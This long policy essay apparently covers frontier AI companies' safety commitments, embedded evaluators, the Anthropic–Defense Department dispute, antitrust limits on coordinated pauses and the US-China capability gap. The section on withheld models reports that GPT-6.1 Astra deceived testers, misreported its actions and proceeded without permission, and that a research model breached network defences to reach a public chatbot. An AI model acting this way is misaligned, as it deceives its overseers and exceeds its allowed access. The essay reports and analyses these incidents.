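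The policies demanded little at first, because no model was dangerous enough to trigger the stricter levels, but they became harder to keep as the models improved. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the level three protections, and Obsolete found that the promise was no longer in its policy. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated. It later added that it had defined the abilities that would require level four, though it had not published the warning-sign tests that the original promise also covered.

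Companies also specified when they might loosen their own safeguards. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to do so if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, which applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

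Such clauses make the restraint in a safety policy conditional on what competitors do. They work a little like tit-for-tat, except that each company responds to its least careful competitor. If three companies have such a clause and a fourth drops its safeguards, all three may lower theirs, even though they would have kept them without the fourth company as a rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the hardest promise in its safety policy, which was to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME magazine that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and also saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Rivals had copied the idea of a safety policy within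 months, but more than two years later they still hadn't given Anthropic enough assurance to keep its promise to stop training.

### Who matched the offer of embedded evaluators

By the summer of 2026 the companies were asking for joint limits instead. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because it applied only if every rival did the same.

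In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. It says intense competitive pressure is why no company or country wants to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, which may be why it attracted wide support. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

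On 12 September, Amodei went further and promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, with a desk, a badge, a company laptop and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Until then, companies had kept tight control over what outsiders published about them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

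When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development, Sam Altman of OpenAI answered the same day that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development*, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right", which did not commit him to anything.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details still needed work, according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. He did not offer to give outsiders access to DeepMind. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) reports that he preferred his own July proposal for a standards body that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee. Companies would submit their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body could also coordinate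 a slowdown if necessary.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He said Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that "other labs can just do this too" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). So of the four rivals, only OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer.

The White House soon got all of them to accept a weaker version. On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who opposed a slowdown. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's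 reports.

The accord creates no legal duties and leaves each company to find its own auditor. Business Standard notes that it doesn't specify a single method of testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Within 17 days, a commitment to outside scrutiny had gone from one company's promise to an accord signed by six. But the president had invited the signatories to the White House, so the accord is weak evidence that companies copy each other voluntarily.

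### How much access the evaluators got

Turning the promises into contracts was harder. Both Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic then became more flexible and let in a team from METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. One of them was Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The two teams work on different terms:

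| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people |
| **Duration** | Meant to be ongoing | Four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **What the company keeps back** | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
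| **Publication** | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation gets far. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

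OpenAI's other three assessors have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

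In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes all four evaluators OpenAI chose but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Amodei had put that check first among an evaluator's tasks. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

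Anthropic's record has flaws too. Most of its other evaluators have less access, and those on its lowest tier need its approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. thezvi doubts that either company has delivered everything "employee-like access" implied, since even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect.

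Even so, this is the clearest case of one AI company copying another's limit. No law required OpenAI to do it. In June its staff could still approve or reject METR's text, but in November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publish findings that OpenAI disliked. Anthropic's example may not fully explain the change, because the Hugging Face breach had already damaged OpenAI's reputation and given it its own reason to invite outsiders in.

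### Models withheld and training stopped

Working with evaluators can be inconvenient, but unlike a delayed release, it doesn't keep a product off the market. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Meta delayed its Muse agent earlier in the year to improve its security, and Zuckerberg stressed that Meta had not first asked everyone else to do the same.

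On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In tests Astra deceived people more than its predecessor had, sometimes by misreporting what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Astra also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI had wanted a model that didn't give up when a task became hard, but greater persistence made the model more likely to overstep its instructions.

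OpenAI gave the test results as the reason for its decision, and those would have been just as bad if Amodei had never written his essay. A model that ignores its instructions might also drive customers away or get its maker sued. The decision could still look like reciprocation, because it came 16 days after Altman had endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

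OpenAI had also stopped some training that month. On 20 September, a research model that was meant to be offline got through a gap in the network's defences and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and staff ended the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped training its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it later described this as a real competitive disadvantage.

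OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Companies prepare such releases well in advance, so the dates don't show that anyone sped up to exploit OpenAI's trouble. There is also no sign that OpenAI's halt led any other company to stop. Anthropic was delaying a training run by late October, but it gave other reasons.

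That October, the Chinese developer Moonshot limited its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in a different way. To reduce misuse, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which made the model worse at hacking.

Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can train it on the missing material. Moonshot still released a less capable product than it could have. Nothing shows that it was following an American example, and other developers have no obvious commercial reason to copy Moonshot.

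### Six weeks in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced further steps that Anthropic was taking alone in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of development, from November to January so that it could protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

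UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to security, monitoring and similar teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic was training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the lost time.

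Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it.

Rivals can't easily confirm that Anthropic delayed pretraining. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But the same post mentions better evidence than the essay. Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal penalties, which makes the disclosure an example of tied hands. No arrangement between AI companies yet gives rivals a similar reason to believe a claimed delay, and the law did so here only because Anthropic happened to be selling shares.

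Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, though they evidently didn't regard it as a disaster.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later ones more capable, although safety work may go ahead. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own delay is about a sixth to a quarter of the one it would accept if its rivals were bound by the same rule. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition reduces the restraint a willing company adopts alone.

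OpenAI published its own statement a few hours later but did not announce a matching delay. The statement proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise in steps as safety methods improve. To help measure progress, OpenAI would regularly publish how well its models predict text, although its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this differently.

OpenAI also said it didn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In the stag hunt, a company in that position keeps racing even if it would rather slow down. Embedded evaluators could help by publicly confirming that a training run had started late. By 5 December none of Anthropic's main rivals had announced a similar delay, but five days is too short to judge their response.

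### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful company can start a "race to the top" that pressures competitors to become more careful too. For example, when new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

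Some limits spread from one company to others, or at least appeared at one company first. Other companies published safety policies after Anthropic did, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic had. Limits that took time or sales away from a company fared much worse. No other company matched Anthropic's delay of the first Claude. The company that had made the pause commitment withdrew it when rivals' speed made it uncomfortable. Companies did stop training or withhold models in 2026, but each acted on its own test results or security worries.

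Amodei's account of recruitment may help explain the difference. Job candidates can praise only practices they have heard of, and a rival can compete for them by adopting something with the same name. Companies therefore have a reason to publish a policy or invite evaluators, but much less reason to give the evaluators full access. A six-week delay in starting a training run is hard for outsiders to see, and rivals would probably have to give up more to match it.

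The limits that spread were also easier to see than those that didn't, and governments had asked for some of them. There are too few cases to separate the effects of cost, visibility and government requests. The evidence for the recruitment effect is Amodei's own recollection. thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

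These cases offer little evidence that rivals speed up when one company holds back. The clearest example of such a response is two graduates copying GPT-2. More often, rivals carried on with what they were already doing, which was enough to put the company holding back at a disadvantage. In February 2026, Anthropic complained that competitors were racing ahead regardless, and its change of policy didn't depend on showing that its restraint had sped them up.

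Amodei admits that a race to the top works best when the careful company leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. This is a serious objection for thezvi, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. WPXI reports that in the weeks before the second essay, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals who read that estimate could see both that Anthropic had kept at least part of its promise to give outsiders access and how fast they would have to move to keep up.

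## Disputes at home over AI companies' limits

When an AI company showed restraint, groups in its home country sometimes reacted more strongly than its rivals did. In 2026, the US government, customers and smaller competitors objected to limits that AI companies had set or called for.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of its employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and some resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

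Other companies, including the data firm Palantir, took over Google's part of Maven. Officials criticised Google, but in 2022 the department still chose it as one of four suppliers for cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, when two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI.

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes Anthropic's dispute with the same department as an apparent return to the tensions over Maven. However, Google had withdrawn from one project, which left the department free to use another supplier's software as it liked, whereas Anthropic wanted to remain a supplier while forbidding two uses of its product.

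### What Anthropic and the Defense Department wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those terms were in force. In July 2025 it also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

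That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department thought the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should determine what the military may do. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.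 Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally applied the label, which the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

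### What rival companies did

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly negotiated "safety theater".

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, acting in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Four technology trade groups filed another brief supporting the company.

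Anthropic had been willing to lose its agreement with the department. The label put much more at risk, and the company gave the court evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Under the theory of costly signals, accepting such losses shows that a company means what it says. But the department could still seek AI from other suppliers for the two uses Anthropic forbade. A foreign government worried about American autonomous weapons could therefore believe Anthropic was sincere and still have little reason to feel safer.

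### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two federal courts:

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A 2010 provision on buying national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Risk the law covers** | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
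| **Ruling** | The label is unlawful (27 August 2026) | The label is lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| **Why the court thought the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Much of the argument concerned whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Michael had written in a memo that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot alter, shut down or observe a model once the department is using it. The department also tests each new model before using it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

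The majority in Washington was more concerned about later versions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas telling Anthropic's lawyer in May that AI would be "totally different" three months later. The department would need new models, and Anthropic would train them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive.

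Katsas had a point, because a developer can train a model to have limits that a customer can't remove by ignoring the contract. But every AI developer trains its own models and could do the same. Anthropic stood out because it had said openly which uses it opposed. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling gives AI companies a reason not to disclose which uses they oppose.

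Two incidents gave the government a more practical complaint. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which according to press reports in the court record was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic said the department had misunderstood, and Amodei confirmed before the government acted that the company had no objection to that use. Still, a commander could reasonably dislike needing a supplier's approval in the middle of an operation.

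The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but shouldn't embed itself in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. That is a good argument for finding another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a much weaker one for forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in unrelated work.

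On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

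The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that other federal agencies may still use Anthropic's products. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

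### Objections to a slowdown

Anthropic had a milder disagreement with the same administration over limits on the speed of AI development. After Amodei's September essay, Trump wrote that fears of AI endangering humanity were overblown and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. But his adviser David Sacks told the companies that they could slow down whenever they liked. The White House was refusing to endorse or organise a slowdown, not ordering companies to keep training.

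On 18 September four people who used AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would slow improvements to the subscriptions the plaintiffs pay for.

Their case depends on proving that there was an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against its harms. But they normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever reasons the companies give, and a joint pause could look like one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how the risk grows with the commitment:

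| Kind of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test also stops its competitors |
| The companies promise each other to pause | Highest, because it resembles a cartel limiting output |

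Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 an engineering association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court rejected this defence, saying that the law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. AI might be different, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from these companies. But a company that made that argument in court could face years of litigation and, if it lost, damages of three times the proven loss.

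Firm promises, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause more believable to rivals, but they would also increase the legal risk by helping a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A company takes the least legal risk by pausing alone, but Felstead and Anthropic both expect that to achieve little. Felstead suggests that regulators could publish guidance on safety agreements. Congress could also require developers to stop at certain danger levels, since complying with a law isn't a conspiracy.

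Antitrust law could also discourage reciprocation. A company might announce that it will pause if its rival does. If the rival then pauses, a plaintiff could call the announcement an offer and the pause an acceptance, even if both companies decided independently. The consumers who sued in September have a harder case, because competitors' similar behaviour doesn't prove an agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman did promise to match Amodei's offer, but that offer was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit anyone's output. Anthropic also released a new model four days after the suit, which makes a secret agreement to slow down less likely.

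### Companies that are behind

Smaller AI companies object that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the whole industry froze, he said, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar complaint about a privately coordinated slowdown. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks companies shut out this way would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

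This is a strong objection to a freeze that binds everyone, but it doesn't apply to a leader that stops alone. If OpenAI and Anthropic each paused for six months and Bellamy's institute carried on, the gap would shrink. A joint limit could also cap capability instead of freezing it. Suppose the leaders' models score 100 on some measure of ability and a smaller company's score 80. A freeze would keep the difference at 20, while a cap of 105 would let the smaller company catch up. The leaders would still have more computing power and more customers, so a cap would only partly answer the complaint.

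Perplexity, another AI company, said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this case at length. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, for example by making competitors adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without government power behind them, because if they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, he writes, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

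Karpf's suspicion fits requests for joint limits better than limits a company accepts alone. Anthropic gained no obvious advantage from the dispute with the Defense Department, or from delaying its next model that autumn. Both may have helped its reputation among customers and recruits, but a company that wanted only to protect its lead would try to slow its competitors before it slowed itself.

### When the government asked for a pause

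The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency wanted any further work to go to a small team that coordinated with it, but the companies argued against slowing down.

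VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google was also involved, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some current encryption. They had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to their models, but they announced no pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Khaleej Times reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI find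 cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) that the statement appeared to confirm that their tests were continuing.

The companies argue, as opponents of a general slowdown do, that the other side will get there anyway. Whether they are right depends on how China would get there. If its best route is theft, each new American discovery adds to what it can steal, and a pause in America would slow China too. If Chinese researchers can find the same weaknesses themselves, a pause would delay American defenders with no benefit to them. Restricting access makes sense in both cases, provided the companies' security is good enough. The NSA may trust that security less than the companies do.

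VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several of them, even though it publicly opposes a slowdown.

### Limits, authority and motives

The Defense Department used Claude under the two restrictions until the autumn of 2025 without treating them as a threat. When the dispute began, the restrictions were the same, but the department now demanded that its suppliers set no limits beyond the law. The dispute therefore seems to have been mainly about who had the right to set limits.

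Suspicion of motives then made the dispute worse. The two courts explained the government's behaviour differently, although Hegseth signed both designations on the same day. Both explanations may be partly right. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the department stopped buying from the company, but anger at Anthropic's public criticism better explains why the department tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic at all.

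Trump objected to the slowdown itself because he thought it would help China. But his administration has privately held back models, so its objection may also depend on who makes the decision. The consumers who sued disliked the prospect of slower progress, though the law helps them only if the companies agreed with each other to slow down. The smaller companies objected because the leaders seemed to be proposing rules that suited themselves. In the cryptography case, the companies accepted restrictions on access but argued that slower research wouldn't work, so that disagreement was at least partly about the limit itself.

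A company that slows its own training restricts only itself, so Sacks could tell it to go ahead and slow down. Anthropic's limits on military use covered only two activities, but they restricted what the government could do with a product it was paying for, which helps explain why they led to the most serious of these disputes.

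## What a US slowdown would mean for China

President Trump objected to an American slowdown because he thought only China would welcome it. David Sacks has similarly argued that the United States is six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This argument assumes Chinese developers would maintain their pace while American ones slowed. But Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, and in a slowdown they would have fewer new ones to learn from.

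In debates about a US slowdown, how the gap between US and Chinese AI would change matters more than its size today, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They separate the capability China produces itself, with its own chips, researchers and data, from the capability it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, copied model outputs, purchased training material and spying.

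### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, scores models on an index of general capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates are close to this but disagree about the trend. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. NDTV reports that the institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, cited an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. On one widely used index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though a recent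 change to the index's method had slightly hurt Chinese models.

All these comparisons use public models. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has warned that the gap may really be widening because American companies have many unreleased models. Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly, so an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds two months to the American lead.

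### What Chinese developers gain by following

The ChinaTalk analysis, from late 2026, concludes that the United States could slow down on its own and still keep a lead. It compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The laboratories stay close partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, hire people who know those methods, or steal them.

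American companies have no better models to copy, so they increasingly improve a model by giving it problems and letting it search for solutions, which takes a lot of computing power. Distillation lets a laboratory skip much of that search by training its model on another model's successful answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

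ChinaTalk's most important numbers come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP thinks this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, likewise estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

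The close match is weaker evidence than it looks. If computing power gave only a ten-month lead, or if Chinese engineers used their chips better than American engineers did, distillation would explain less of the gap. IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments, but there is little evidence of this kind. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese models were several months behind, even though Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

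ChinaTalk's writer thinks following is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of the benefit. American companies pay high prices for new training data and for the practice tasks models learn from. The same material often sells for much less months later. A lab that waits until the price has fallen by 90% can get the same result and spend the savings on something else.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) then failed to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November as planned. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on these safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.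 One anonymous account of one late model is thin evidence, but it suggests that copying US models had mattered to Chinese AI development.

### Delaying releases and limiting computing power

American companies could slow down by continuing to build models but holding each one back longer for testing. They could also limit what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. The ChinaTalk analysis finds that these two approaches would affect the US lead very differently.

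Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in March. A Chinese laboratory learns from it and matches it in October, nine months after the Americans finished. Without an American model to learn from, it would have needed until the following February. If the Americans had held the model back until September, the Chinese laboratory would have had only five months to learn from it before February, when it would have caught up anyway. It would have caught up some time between October and February, so the real gap would have grown from nine months to as many as 13.

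Customers would wait until September for the American model and could have a Chinese equivalent by February at the latest, so the gap between public models would shrink from seven months to five or less. American companies would lose sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would necessarily gain them. Capabilities would keep growing just as fast inside American laboratories, and a Chinese government that worries about hidden American models would have more reason to worry.

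A limit on computing power does slow that growth, so it costs more of the lead. IFP's figures allow a rough calculation. An advantage of 16 times is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 3.25 months:

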